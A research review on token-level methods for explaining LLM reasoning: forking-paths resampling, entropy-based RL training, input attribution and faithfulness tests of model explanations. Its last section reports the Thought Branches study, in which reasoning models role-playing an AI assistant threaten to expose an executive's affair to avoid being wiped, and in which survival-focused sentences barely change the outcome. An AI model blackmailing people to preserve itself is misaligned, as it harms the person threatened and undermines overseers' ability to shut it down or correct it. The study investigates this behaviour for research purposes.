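The strongest support for this reply comes from *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026). It compared three base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, in four pairs because one base model had two trained versions. When both models in a pair were given the same text, their most likely next tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. The base model's entropy at those positions was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere, and the trained model's most likely token was usually the base model's second or third most likely.

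The researchers then generated text with the base model, but replaced its token with the trained model's most probable token wherever the two differed. This matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, which they present as evidence that these few tokens cause the whole improvement. The match is expected, because using the trained model's most probable token at every step produces the same text as greedy decoding from that model. The informative results are that so few swaps were needed and that random substitutions did not help.

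In a more informative variant of the experiment, the researchers swapped in the trained model's token only where the two models disagreed and the base model's entropy was above 1.2. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. Accuracy matched the trained model's in one pair, came close in another, and improved substantially in the other two. So in at least some models, most of the changes that matter are at uncertain tokens. Entropy identified where to make the changes, but the trained model still had to supply the right token. Because the experiment compares two models, it doesn't show which tokens determined the answer in a particular reply, and it would miss any confident mistake that both models share.

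Akgül and colleagues then trained models only at high-entropy positions, without the usual reinforcement learning, using 50 problems and 20 attempted solutions to each. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.2% on six mathematics tests, compared with 41.0% and 48.5% for two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers estimate that their training cost $5, while the other two versions cost $600 and $6,300. Training on uncertain tokens can therefore be enough to get results comparable to reinforcement learning. Their main follow-up tests varied the entropy threshold and removed the penalty for wrong solutions, but did not include the same training at randomly chosen positions, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to choosing tokens by entropy.

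Li and colleagues did include a random comparison when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with different weights on the tokens:

| How training weighted the tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| All equally (plain GRPO) | 51.3 |
| At random | 51.1 |
| By entropy | 52.5 |
| By effect on the answer, fast estimate (OAR-G) | 53.2 |
| By effect on the answer, blanking each token (OAR-P) | 53.7 |

Weighting tokens by entropy worked better than weighting them at random, so entropy carries useful information, but it produced only half the gain that came from measuring each token's effect on the answer. With a version of the model specialised in mathematics, it produced about a quarter.

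Training can also ignore most tokens for a mathematical reason. Each update raises or lowers the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, and the slope of that log-probability with respect to the token's own logit is $1 - p$. The slope is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5, but 0.001 for one with probability 0.999. Nearly certain tokens barely respond to training, so training on them alone achieves little and they can be left out with little loss. This would hold even if many of the uncertain tokens were only choices between different ways of saying "so". It does not explain why leaving out the low-entropy tokens improved the larger Qwen models. The idea that leaving them out keeps those models exploring may be right.

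Wang, Xu and colleagues found that rewarding uncertainty (high entropy) at every token during training hurt Qwen2.5-7B's performance. It scored 57.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 77.6% for plain GRPO. Giving extra credit to the planning phrases instead raised the score to 80.2%. The planning-phrase method had mixed results on Llama 3.1 8B, where two of the six scores fell slightly.

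Uncertain tokens can also help distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. Pathak and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the least likely 10% of tokens in each chain of thought, and the average often differed clearly between the two groups. But their measure of this difference ignores its direction, and in one combination of model and test, the wrong solutions had the higher average.

Training and whole-reply scores both combine many tokens, so including a few hundred harmless synonyms has a limited effect. Explaining one particular answer means interpreting individual tokens, where combining them doesn't help. A highlighted "Thus" may be the point where the solution changed direction, or just one of four words with the same meaning. The only way to find out is to replace it and see how the text continues.

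## Resampling from each token to find where an answer was settled

A token mattered to the answer only if replacing it leads to a finished reply with a different answer, because the text that follows can undo the change. In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), a model is asked who proposed the theory of relativity and replies "Albert Einstein did." If someone replaces "Einstein" with "Schweitzer", a model that knows the answer may still finish with "Albert Schweitzer didn't, but Albert Einstein did."

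*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Forking Paths Analysis, which applies this principle to every position in a reply. It is the most direct method so far for finding where in a text the answer was settled.

### From continuations to an outcome distribution

The analysis starts with one reply, the base path, which the model writes by greedy decoding. At each position, the software lists up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. For each of these, including the one in the base path, it takes the base path up to that position, adds the token, and has the model finish the reply 30 times. A second language model then extracts the final answer from each continuation.

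Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and three tokens pass the 5% threshold at one position. The counts below are invented.

| Token | Probability | Continuations ending in A | Continuations ending in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| because | 0.6 | 27 | 3 |
| but | 0.3 | 6 | 24 |
| so | 0.1 | 24 | 6 |

Each row gives the outcome distribution for one token. After "because", A's share is 27/30, or 0.9. After "but" it is 0.2, and after "so" it is 0.8. The outcome distribution for the position is the average of the rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

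$$o_t = \sum_v P(v \mid w_{<t})\; o_{t,v}$$

Here $o_{t,v}$ is the outcome distribution after token $v$ at position $t$. A's share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.68. Pooling the 90 continuations without weighting them would give 0.63, which is too low because "but" gets as many continuations as "because" although the model writes it half as often.

A's share rises from 0.68 to 0.9 at the next position if the base path continues with "because", and falls to 0.2 if it continues with "but". Pang and colleagues' test for forks had no continuations from the original token to compare with those from an alternative. Here every alternative's continuations are compared with the original token's, so a model evenly split between answers no longer produces forks by accident.

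The averaging also sets a limit on how much any token can change the outcome. If the chosen token $v^*$ has probability $p$, and $o_{\text{rest}}$ is the average outcome distribution after all the other tokens, then

$$o_{t,v^*} - o_t = (1-p)\,(o_{t,v^*} - o_{\text{rest}})$$

In the example, 0.9 − 0.68 = 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.35) = 0.22. When the model writes a token with probability $p$, no answer's share can move by more than $1-p$. A token with a probability of 0.99 can move it by at most one percentage point, however important the word looks. If a model writes a wrong date with that probability and builds its argument on it, the mistake was already nearly certain before the date appeared, and the answer was settled earlier. A token with a probability of 0.1 could move the shares by up to 90 points, but it might not move them at all. This limit is the only firm connection between the probabilities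 on a path and its forks, and it can only rule tokens out as forks.

### Finding sudden changes

A reply of 150 tokens produces 150 outcome distributions. To find sudden changes among them, Bigelow and colleagues first reduce each distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the reply. A statistical model then divides the resulting curve into straight segments and estimates how likely a break, or change point, is at each token. They count a reply as having a change point if the evidence for at least one break outweighs the evidence for none by nine to one.

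The single number makes the calculation manageable but can hide a change. If three answers start out equally likely, a move from 60% A, 20% B and 20% C to 20% A, 60% B and 20% C leaves the distance from the start the same. The detector also tended to find breaks in almost flat curves, so the researchers adjusted its noise settings by hand. The number of change points found depends partly on these choices.

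The study applied the method to a version of GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 items for most tasks and about 54 for HotpotQA. One base path took about a million tokens and cost roughly $2, and the whole study cost about $500.

| Task | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Replies with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up after people flip it or don't | 0% |
| StoryCloze | Write a five-sentence story with one of two given endings | 7% |
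| GSM8K | Solve school-level math word problems | 27% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice math word problems | 30% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts to answer a question | 32% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |

In most replies without a change point, the model stayed confident in one answer throughout. On CoinFlip, the answer was usually fixed before the first token. But the stories often drifted slowly from one ending towards the other, so no single token settled the ending.

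The high figure for LastLetter is less interesting than it looks. In many of those replies, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model wrote the joined letters, which settled it because they are the answer. AQuA and MMLU also had many change points near the end. The percentages measure how often the outcome changed suddenly somewhere in the reply, not how often a step in the reasoning changed it. In HotpotQA and GSM8K, most of the change points came in the middle, where they are more likely to reflect such a step.

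### The wrong actress

In one HotpotQA question, GPT-3.5 had to identify the American actress born on June 19, 1972. For about the first 33 tokens, the most common answer among the continuations was the correct one, Robin Tunney. From the token "Mia" onward, nearly every continuation ended in Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the continuations ended in quite different answers.

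The base path was greedy, so "Mia" was the most probable token at that position, even though Robin Tunney had been the most common answer in the continuations from earlier positions. In the small tree from the beginning, the most probable first token likewise leads away from the most probable text. A few tokens later, GPT-3.5 made a second false statement, placing Mia Sara in a film she wasn't in. The answer no longer depended on this error, though a reader checking the reasoning might think it was decisive.

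Bigelow and colleagues compared the curve with three simpler estimates of confidence. When they sampled 300 complete replies from the start, Robin Tunney was the most common answer. When they added "Therefore, the answer is:" to the end of the base path and read the probability of the next token, Mia Sara had nearly 100%. The model also stated a confidence of nearly 100% when asked. At the first token of the same reply, the leading answer had only about a 40% share. The two figures near 100% are high because, as with the price of the lamp, the text already names Mia Sara as the actress.

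Some forks involved less obvious tokens. In a physics question from MMLU, the model wrote out a formula that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct answer, but then began the result with "9" (54% probability) instead of "8" (29%) and gave 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. In a GSM8K problem about electricity use, most continuations ended with $3,528 if the model opened a bracket at a certain point and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. Both were wrong, and the correct answer, 21, had been the most common at the start of the reply before it disappeared. In their abstract for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, Bigelow and colleagues give another surprising fork, a space in place of a colon.

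You could not have identified the change points from the probabilities of the tokens on the path. Across all the replies, a token's probability had almost no correlation with the chance that it was a change point, and likelier tokens were slightly more often change points. Bigelow and colleagues add that many of the clearest change points were at tokens with high probabilities. Given the limit of $1-p$, those probabilities can't have been very close to one unless the detector placed the break a few tokens away from the real change. By "high" they may well mean something like the 54% of the "9", which is near the top of their logarithmic scale.

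GPT-3.5 is old, and its reasoning was short. *Token-Level Forking Paths in Reasoning Traces*, an informal blog post, applies a simpler version of the method to a Qwen3 reasoning model, with 20 continuations per token and three hand-picked examples. In one, the success rate jumped from about 30% to about 80% when the model correctly recalled where something lies in relation to a muscle. The phrase began with "anterior", which had a probability of only 14%. The other tokens at that position must have led to success about 22% of the time on average, since 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86 × 0.22 is about 0.3. In another example, the model guessed option H before reasoning much about it, and the success rate rose from about 30% to between 80% and 100%. The examples show that such jumps also happen in a reasoning model, but not how common they are.

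### The chance of leaving the path

A change point can only appear where the likely outcome shifted along the base path. If another token had a 30% chance of being written instead of "Mia", but the outcome already leaned towards Mia Sara, the curve might barely move when the model wrote "Mia". Bigelow and colleagues therefore also ask how likely the model was, at some point along the path, to write an alternative that leads to a different outcome. They estimate this with survival analysis, which other fields use to estimate how long patients live or machine parts last.

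The hazard at a position is the total probability of the alternative tokens whose outcome distributions differ from the base token's by more than a threshold. Suppose the base path in the invented example takes "because". Each answer's share after "but" differs from its share after "because" by 0.7, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.7^2}$, or 0.99, which is above the study's main threshold of 0.6. The distance for "so" is 0.14. Only "but" counts as a fork, and the hazard is its probability, 0.3.

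The survival function combines the hazards into the probability of getting past all of them. Its standard form, as given in *Reduction techniques for survival analysis*, multiplies the chances of getting past each one:

$$S(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(i)\bigr)$$

Survival is the product of one minus each hazard, so hazards of 0.3 and 0.1 at two positions give 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. Bigelow and colleagues instead print one minus the product of the hazards, which gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.97. This can't be a survival function, because it rises as the text gets longer and equals one as soon as a single position has no forks. They also describe curves that fall along the reply, with average final values between 0.13 for MMLU and 0.33 for AQuA. To get 0.13 from the printed formula, nearly every token would need a hazard close to one. They most likely used the standard formula in their calculations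 and misprinted it in the paper.

Survival can be low even when no single token looks decisive. A hazard of just 1% at each of 200 tokens brings it down to $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. The calculation also treats a harmless alternative as if the model had stayed on the base path, but new wording leads to different text with its own forks. So a survival of 0.13 doesn't mean that 87% of fresh replies would give another answer. Sampling complete replies measures that share directly and takes much less compute.

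None of the CoinFlip replies had a change point, yet average survival was 0.20. Survival can be this low without a change point. If 32 positions each had a single forking alternative with a probability of 5%, survival would be $0.95^{32}$, or 0.19, while the curve would show only small, brief dips. But the low survival seems odd if GPT-3.5 usually fixes its answer before the first token, as Bigelow and colleagues conclude from the flat curves, because most alternatives should then lead back to that answer. Across all tasks, survival had no correlation with the number of change points. The researchers take this to mean that the two analyses find different kinds of fork, which is reasonable, although errors in either analysis would also weaken the correlation.

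### Counting a continuation's probability twice

One possible source of error is in the definition of the outcome distribution itself. The invented example gave each of a token's 30 continuations equal weight. The printed formula instead multiplies each one by its own probability:

$$o_{t,v} = \sum_s P(x^{(s)} \mid w_{<t}, v)\; R(x^{(s)})$$

Here $x^{(s)}$ is a continuation and $R$ marks which answer it gives. The sum is correct if it runs over every possible continuation, because each appears exactly once. If it runs over sampled continuations, it counts their probabilities twice, because a likely continuation appears more often in the sample and also gets a larger weight each time.

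Suppose a model has one way of reaching A, with probability 0.5, and five ways of reaching B, with probability 0.1 each. A and B are then equally likely. A typical sample of 30 has the A text 15 times and each B text three times, so a plain count also gives equal shares. Weighting every sample by its probability gives A a total of 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 and B a total of 15 × 0.1 = 1.5, so A's share after rescaling is 83%.

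The weights can be used validly by counting each distinct text once, however often it came up. This correctly gives 0.5 for A and 5 × 0.1 for B. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* derives this version for semantic entropy and tests it on a made-up distribution of four texts. With few samples, it was more biased than plain counting, but it became stable much faster as samples were added. The paper recommends it only when the sample includes texts with a very high probability, as samples of short answers often do. When asked when the Declaration of Independence was signed, the paper's model wrote exactly the same sentence in three of five samples.

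Continuations of a chain of thought don't repeat like that. Thirty samples of a hundred tokens each will usually be thirty different texts, which together hold a tiny part of the total probability. If we weighted them by probability, a continuation with a logprob of −100 would get $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of one with a logprob of −105. The outcome distribution would then depend mostly on one or two continuations, and shorter ones would have an advantage because of their length.

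This would distort the survival analysis most. If two tokens both lead to A half the time, but a single continuation dominates each batch, the two batches will favor opposite answers about half the time. The distance between them will then be 1.41, far above the threshold. Harmless alternatives would look like forks, and survival would be much too low. With plain counts of 30, such a pair would exceed the threshold by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons.

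It is unclear whether the published results have this problem. Bigelow and colleagues say that their distributions are weighted in this way. But for the two replies where they show the comparison, the distribution at the first token matches the answers in 300 complete replies, which is what plain counts should produce. The survival figures are less secure than the Mia Sara result, which would hold either way because the outcome stayed changed over many positions, with fresh continuations at each.

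### How much of the movement was noise

Resampling takes much more computation as replies get longer. A reply of 150 tokens, with an average of 1.5 tokens to test at each position and 30 continuations for each, requires 6,750 continuations. If they average 75 tokens, the model has to generate about half a million tokens. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens has 67 times as many positions, and each continuation is also about 67 times as long, so the total is more than two billion. Bigelow and colleagues found that 10 to 20 continuations per token gave nearly the same number of change points as 30. Using that many reduces the computation by between a third and two thirds, but it still grows with the square of the reply's length.

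With few continuations, though, the curves are jagged, and a small fork is hard to tell from sampling noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) collected enough data to separate the two. An AI research agent called Silico carried out the study and wrote the first draft under human direction. The study tested two eight-billion-parameter models on 100 questions from a reduced version of MMLU. One was an instruction-tuned Llama 3, resampled at every token. The other was a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, resampled at every sentence because its replies are longer. Each alternative got 200 continuations. The dataset took 1.77 billion tokens, or about nine million per reply.

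For two questions, the researchers used up to 1,000 continuations. The curves became mostly smooth, staying flat or drifting slowly for long stretches, with sharp changes at a few forks. Most of the small jumps in the curves with fewer samples were sampling noise and would have looked different in a second run. The 2024 study had described GPT-3.5 as considerably more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest. The newer result comes from other models, so it can't show how much of that chaos was real, but using 30 continuations would produce this kind of noise with any model.

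The size of the noise follows from the counts. If a token's batch has $S$ continuations, the standard error of an answer's share at a position is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{S} \sum_v P(v)^2\, o_v (1 - o_v)}$$

where $P(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ and $o_v$ is the answer's share after it. For the example with "because", "but" and "so", the sum is 0.048. The standard error is 4 percentage points with 30 continuations, 1.6 with 200, and 0.7 with 1,000. Halving the noise takes four times as many continuations. With 30, two neighbouring positions with identical true shares will often appear to differ by five points or more.

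To check this, the researchers split the 1,000 continuations into groups and measured how much the groups disagreed. On a logarithmic plot, the disagreement fell with a slope of −0.49, close to the −0.5 predicted by the square-root law, and it stayed within about 2% of what random sampling should produce. The match also suggests that this study used plain counts, although it repeats the description of weighting by the continuation's probability. Independent samples from any fixed distribution follow the square-root law, so the match confirms that the measurements are sound but reveals little about language models. The discovery is that neighbouring positions mostly have nearly the same distribution, which the sampling does not guarantee.

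### What smoothing saves

If neighbouring positions have similar distributions, they can share their samples. *Forking Fast* uses a change-point detector to divide the reply into segments, then averages the counts of nearby positions within each segment, giving more weight to closer ones. Averaging across segments would blur the abrupt change at a fork. The table shows how many times more continuations the unsmoothed estimates would need to be as accurate as the smoothed ones.

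| Continuations per alternative | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | Reasoning model, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Smoothing helps most when samples are scarce. In one example, sampling 20 continuations at every second token took 1% of the compute of the full analysis, closely reproduced its curve and found the same forks.

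But these figures average over all positions, and most positions are in flat stretches where pooling is easy. Smoothing helps less near the forks, which matter most for finding where an answer was settled. *Forking Fast* measures a fork's size by the share of continuations that would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other. For forks above 10%, smoothing still improved the estimates nearby. Above 15% the advantage faded, and on the 21 questions with forks above 20%, smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw counts. A single large fork like the Mia Sara one needs little smoothing anyway, because it stands out from the noise.

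Skipping positions carries a similar risk. With 30 continuations, the error near forks rose from 0.067 when the researchers resampled every fourth token to 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. It hardly grew at wider spacings, because resampling every sixteenth token already missed the fork altogether. A first pass that skips positions can show roughly where the outcome changes, but identifying the token requires dense resampling around that place.

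The method's uncertainty estimates were also too low. Its 90% intervals contained the true share only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it, and the researchers advise against using them. They tuned the method on two questions from one model and tested it only on multiple-choice answers. They also cut off the reasoning model's continuations at 1,536 tokens, which is short for such a model. In one of that model's replies, the fork they detected was the point where continuations stopped reaching any answer, so a sudden change in the outcome distribution may not be a switch between two answers.

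### What a fork leaves unexplained

A fork is good evidence that a token in the text affected the answer. Everything a model carries from one token to the next can be recomputed from the text so far, so when two batches of continuations start from texts that differ in one token, that token is the only systematic difference between them. If the batches end in different answers and are large enough to rule out chance, the choice of token caused the difference, which a display of token probabilities cannot establish.

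The result still applies to only one base path. Another reply to the same question could reach Mia Sara through a different sentence and fork elsewhere. The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. In some HotpotQA replies, the extraction model counted two wordings of one answer as two outcomes, so the curves showed a clear pattern that reflected only differences in phrasing.

When the outcome forks at a bracket or space, the model may have no plan and be making up its answer as it goes, which is close to what Bigelow and colleagues suggest. But the bracket could also lead into a line of reasoning that the network had already partly prepared, and the outcome curves would look the same. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Bigelow and colleagues found that a model's internal activations can predict its future outcome distribution, so the activations contain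 some information about where the text is heading.

The fork at "Mia" also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 preferred that name to "Robin". Both actresses were born on June 19, so the model may have matched the day and missed the year. Or Mia Sara's name may have appeared more often with birthdays in its training text. Resampling can't distinguish these explanations, because it keeps the question and the model fixed and both explanations predict the same curve. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues resample whole sentences to test whether the reasons a model states affect what it does, but GPT-3.5 stated no reason for picking Mia Sara. A simple first test would be to remove "June 19" from the question, leave the year, and see whether "Mia" is still the most probable name.

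## Whether the path reveals what influenced the model

Removing "June 19" to see whether "Mia" becomes less likely is a simple example of input attribution, which scores each part of a prompt by its influence on the output. Token probabilities help because they can show influence even when the text stays the same. If removing a sentence lowers a word's probability from 0.95 to 0.6, greedy decoding still writes the word, but the drop shows that the sentence had supported it. Calculating the score requires comparing two prompts, so the probabilities along a single path are not enough.

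### Removing parts of the prompt

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present MExGen, a method for explaining summaries and answers that a model bases on a supplied text. It keeps the original output fixed, shortens the input, and measures how likely the model would now be to write the same output:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

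Here $y$ is the original output of $\ell$ tokens and $x$ is the input, whole or shortened. The simplest version drops one piece of the input at a time and scores the piece by how far $S$ falls. Suppose the output has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and removing one sentence from the input lowers the second probability to 0.1. $S$ falls from −0.16 to −1.20, so the sentence scores 1.04.

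Dropping one piece at a time fails when either of two pieces is enough to produce the output, because both then score zero. This would happen with the earlier model that used the test results or the professor's remark, whichever was present. Two other versions of MExGen can detect such cases because they also drop small groups of pieces together. One of them, C-LIME, fits a linear model to the results of many random deletions. To limit the computation, MExGen scores whole sentences first and splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words.

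The formula requires the probability of a text chosen in advance, and an interface that returns logprobs only for newly generated text can't provide it. MExGen therefore also has scores that use only text. The model writes a new output from the shortened input, and a separate program measures how similar that output is to the original output.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues are only partly right that some text-only scores give explanations close to those from log-probabilities. In the two comparisons they show, the text-only rankings of the input had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.58 with the log-probability ranking, and 0.68 to 0.95 with one another, so the two kinds of score order the input quite differently. They match better on which few pieces matter most. The closest text-only score, BERTScore, could find those pieces better than PartitionSHAP, a rival method that used the log-probabilities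 themselves.

The evidence for MExGen comes from deleting the pieces of input that each method ranks highest, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output's score drops. By this test, MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. It also beat the models' own rankings of what mattered in their input. The margin was twofold for the small Granite 3.3 when MExGen used log-probabilities, but slight for DeepSeek-V3 on one of its two datasets. The test favours MExGen somewhat, because MExGen also works by deleting text and often uses the same score.

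In a study with 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore version explained the summary better, and 35% chose the log-probability version. These results are evidence of how plausible the practitioners found the explanations, not of how faithfully the explanations reflect what influenced the model.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* describes a method for models that sample their text and are accessible only through an interface. The method compares distributions of outputs instead of single outputs.

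### Averaging over the words that could have been there

Deleting a word can leave a prompt that no longer makes sense. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep every position in the prompt and ask how likely the response would be if the token at one position were unknown:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(r \mid p_{i \to v})\, B(v)}$$

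In this formula $r$ is the response, $p$ is the prompt, and $p_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $i$. $B(v)$ is the probability of $v$ at that position given the rest of the prompt, including the words after it. A language model only predicts forwards, so Shilpika and colleagues work this out with Bayes' rule:

$$B(v) = \frac{P(v \mid p_{<i})\; P(p_{>i} \mid p_{<i}, v)}{\sum_u P(u \mid p_{<i})\; P(p_{>i} \mid p_{<i}, u)}$$

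A replacement gets more weight if the earlier words make it likely and if it makes the later words likely.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.9 when asked for the capital of France, and 0.01 when asked about any other country. If the rest of the question gives "France" a 20% chance of being the missing word, the denominator is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.188, and "France" scores 1.57. If the question also says that the country is home to the Louvre, and this raises the chance of "France" to 91%, the score falls to 0.09. The model may rely on the word as much as before, but the rest of the prompt now makes the word easy to guess. A score near zero can therefore mean that a word was redundant rather than ignored.

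A negative score means that the response would have been more likely with the token unknown. Shilpika and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B a prompt that began with the word "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched, and the model gave a rambling reply. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model gave a higher probability to an ending that would have made the word "Sentence". Changing the word to "Sentence", or even to the nonsense word "Passentence", made the reply more coherent. This is a useful check on the score, because the change it pointed to worked, but it is one case.

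Shilpika and colleagues also compared the score with five other attribution methods, using deletion tests like the ones Sun describes, and report that it usually did about as well or better. The comparison covered seven prompts and six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is too little to rank the methods. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt of 50, computing the score requires five million runs of the model, although leaving out unlikely replacements would reduce that. The score measures how strongly the response depends on a word, however the network processes it, and they don't claim that it describes the model's decision process.

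The text a model has already written further complicates attribution, because later tokens depend on it as well as on the prompt. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of translating "The dog is black" into French. The words "Le chien est" help a model predict "noir", but its meaning comes from "black". Across 120 questions, an attribution method assigned 29% of the influence on each new token to the answer's earlier tokens and 25% to the question. It would be a mistake to conclude from such figures that the prompt didn't matter, because the prompt helped produce the earlier tokens. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

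This matters most for reasoning models. If a hint leads the reasoning to option B and the reasoning ends by naming B, removing the hint but keeping the reasoning will barely lower the probability of B as the final answer. An attribution for that one token would therefore assign the hint almost no influence, even though the hint led the model to B.

### How much depends on the replacement

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, compared attribution scores, which estimate each token's influence on the answer, with the effects of replacing tokens. Their own score uses the model's attention weights, not its output probabilities. It treats the weights as an electrical network, in which strong attention means low resistance, and rates each token by its single route of least resistance to the answer. They replaced tokens with others of the same kind, such as one filler word with another, and measured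 how far the answer's logit or log-probability moved. The rank correlation between the scores and these effects ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across nine sets of prompts.

They replaced each token twice, with different random words, and the effects of the two replacements correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. So a token's influence depends a good deal on what replaces it, and an attribution based on a single replacement will be noisy. RIFT predicted the effect of one replacement 77% to 96% as well as the other replacement did.

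An older method called attention flow did much worse. In 383 of 384 prompts given to the Qwen3 models, it ranked the tokens in the order they appeared, regardless of what they were. A reader shown those scores would learn only the order of the words, even though the scores come from inside the model.

RIFT's tests used prompts of at most 307 tokens, one-token answers, and models with up to four billion parameters. On the artificial tasks, a rule that only marked the facts needed for the answer scored 0.65 to 0.70, so much of RIFT's success on those tasks probably comes from distinguishing relevant facts from filler.

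### Explanations that leave out what moved the probabilities

Researchers can also use changes in probability to test a model's written explanation. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) identified two faults in the earlier test, which inserts a word into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions it. A model could pass by copying the whole input into every explanation. The test also ignores insertions that shift the probabilities without changing the answer.

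Their correlational counterfactual test measures the size of the shift by the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

$P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the probabilities of answer $a$ before and after a word is inserted. The test's score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the distance from $P$ to $Q$ and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

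Suppose someone inserts one word into each of two yes-or-no questions, and the model's explanation mentions only the second word.

| Inserted word | Probability of "yes" | Most likely answer | Distance | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 → 0.51 | changes to yes | 0.02 | no |
| Second | 0.01 → 0.49 | stays no | 0.48 | yes |

The earlier test counts only the first word, because only that one changed the answer, and judges the explanation unfaithful. The new test compares both. The distances average 0.25 and the mentions average 0.5 (counting yes as 1), so the correlation is

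$$\frac{(-0.23)(-0.5) + (0.23)(0.5)}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.23^2}\,\sqrt{2 \times 0.5^2}} = \frac{0.23}{0.23} = 1$$

The explanations mention the word that affected the output and omit the one that barely did. With two cases, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, or undefined if the model mentions both words, so a real test needs many more cases.

In one case, Llama 2 70B was given a sentence about a carriage pulled by four horses and asked to judge the claim that the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted its answer probabilities by a distance of 0.7, and its new explanation was that joyous horses aren't scrawny. The model scored 0.41 across thousands of such sentence pairs but only 0.08 on commonsense questions, although the earlier test had rated its commonsense explanations the best of the three datasets. Those explanations were long and repeated much of the question,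 so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words had affected the answer.

The test checks only whether the explanation contains the inserted word, so it misses synonyms and accepts a muddled argument that mentions the word. It may also need token probabilities less than its inventors first thought. In a follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) introduced a version without token probabilities that accounts for most of the variation in the original score. Across 75 models, larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found the same trend when models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points, though this can't continue for many doublings.

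### Stated reasons with almost no effect

An explanation can also mention something that made no difference. In *Thought Branches*, presented at ICLR 2026, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) look for such cases by resampling whole sentences of a chain of thought, much as Bigelow and colleagues resampled tokens.

In their main example, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant at an invented company. Alex reads in the company's email that Kyle, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him. The models' reasoning can include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which seem to explain the threat.

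Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. The importance of a sentence $S_i$ is the difference between two outcome distributions:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\, p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i}) \,\right]$$

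$A_{S_i}$ is the outcome when the original sentence is kept. $A'$ is the outcome after resampling, counting only continuations whose new sentence $T_i$ differs in meaning from the original. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

All kinds of sentence looked about equally important by this measure. But after a sentence about survival is removed, the model can write another one two lines later, so the idea may still be in the text. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again whenever a similar sentence appeared, and defined a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this took until no similar sentence appeared. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

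Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmailed Kyle half the time, a divergence that small would mean a change of two to four percentage points, and two batches of 100 continuations could easily differ by that much by chance. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

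However, the stricter measure exaggerates the importance of plans, because a chain of thought that never again mentions a plan to threaten Kyle is, almost by definition, unlikely to end in a threat. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, because there was hardly any effect even though no such obstacle prevented finding one.

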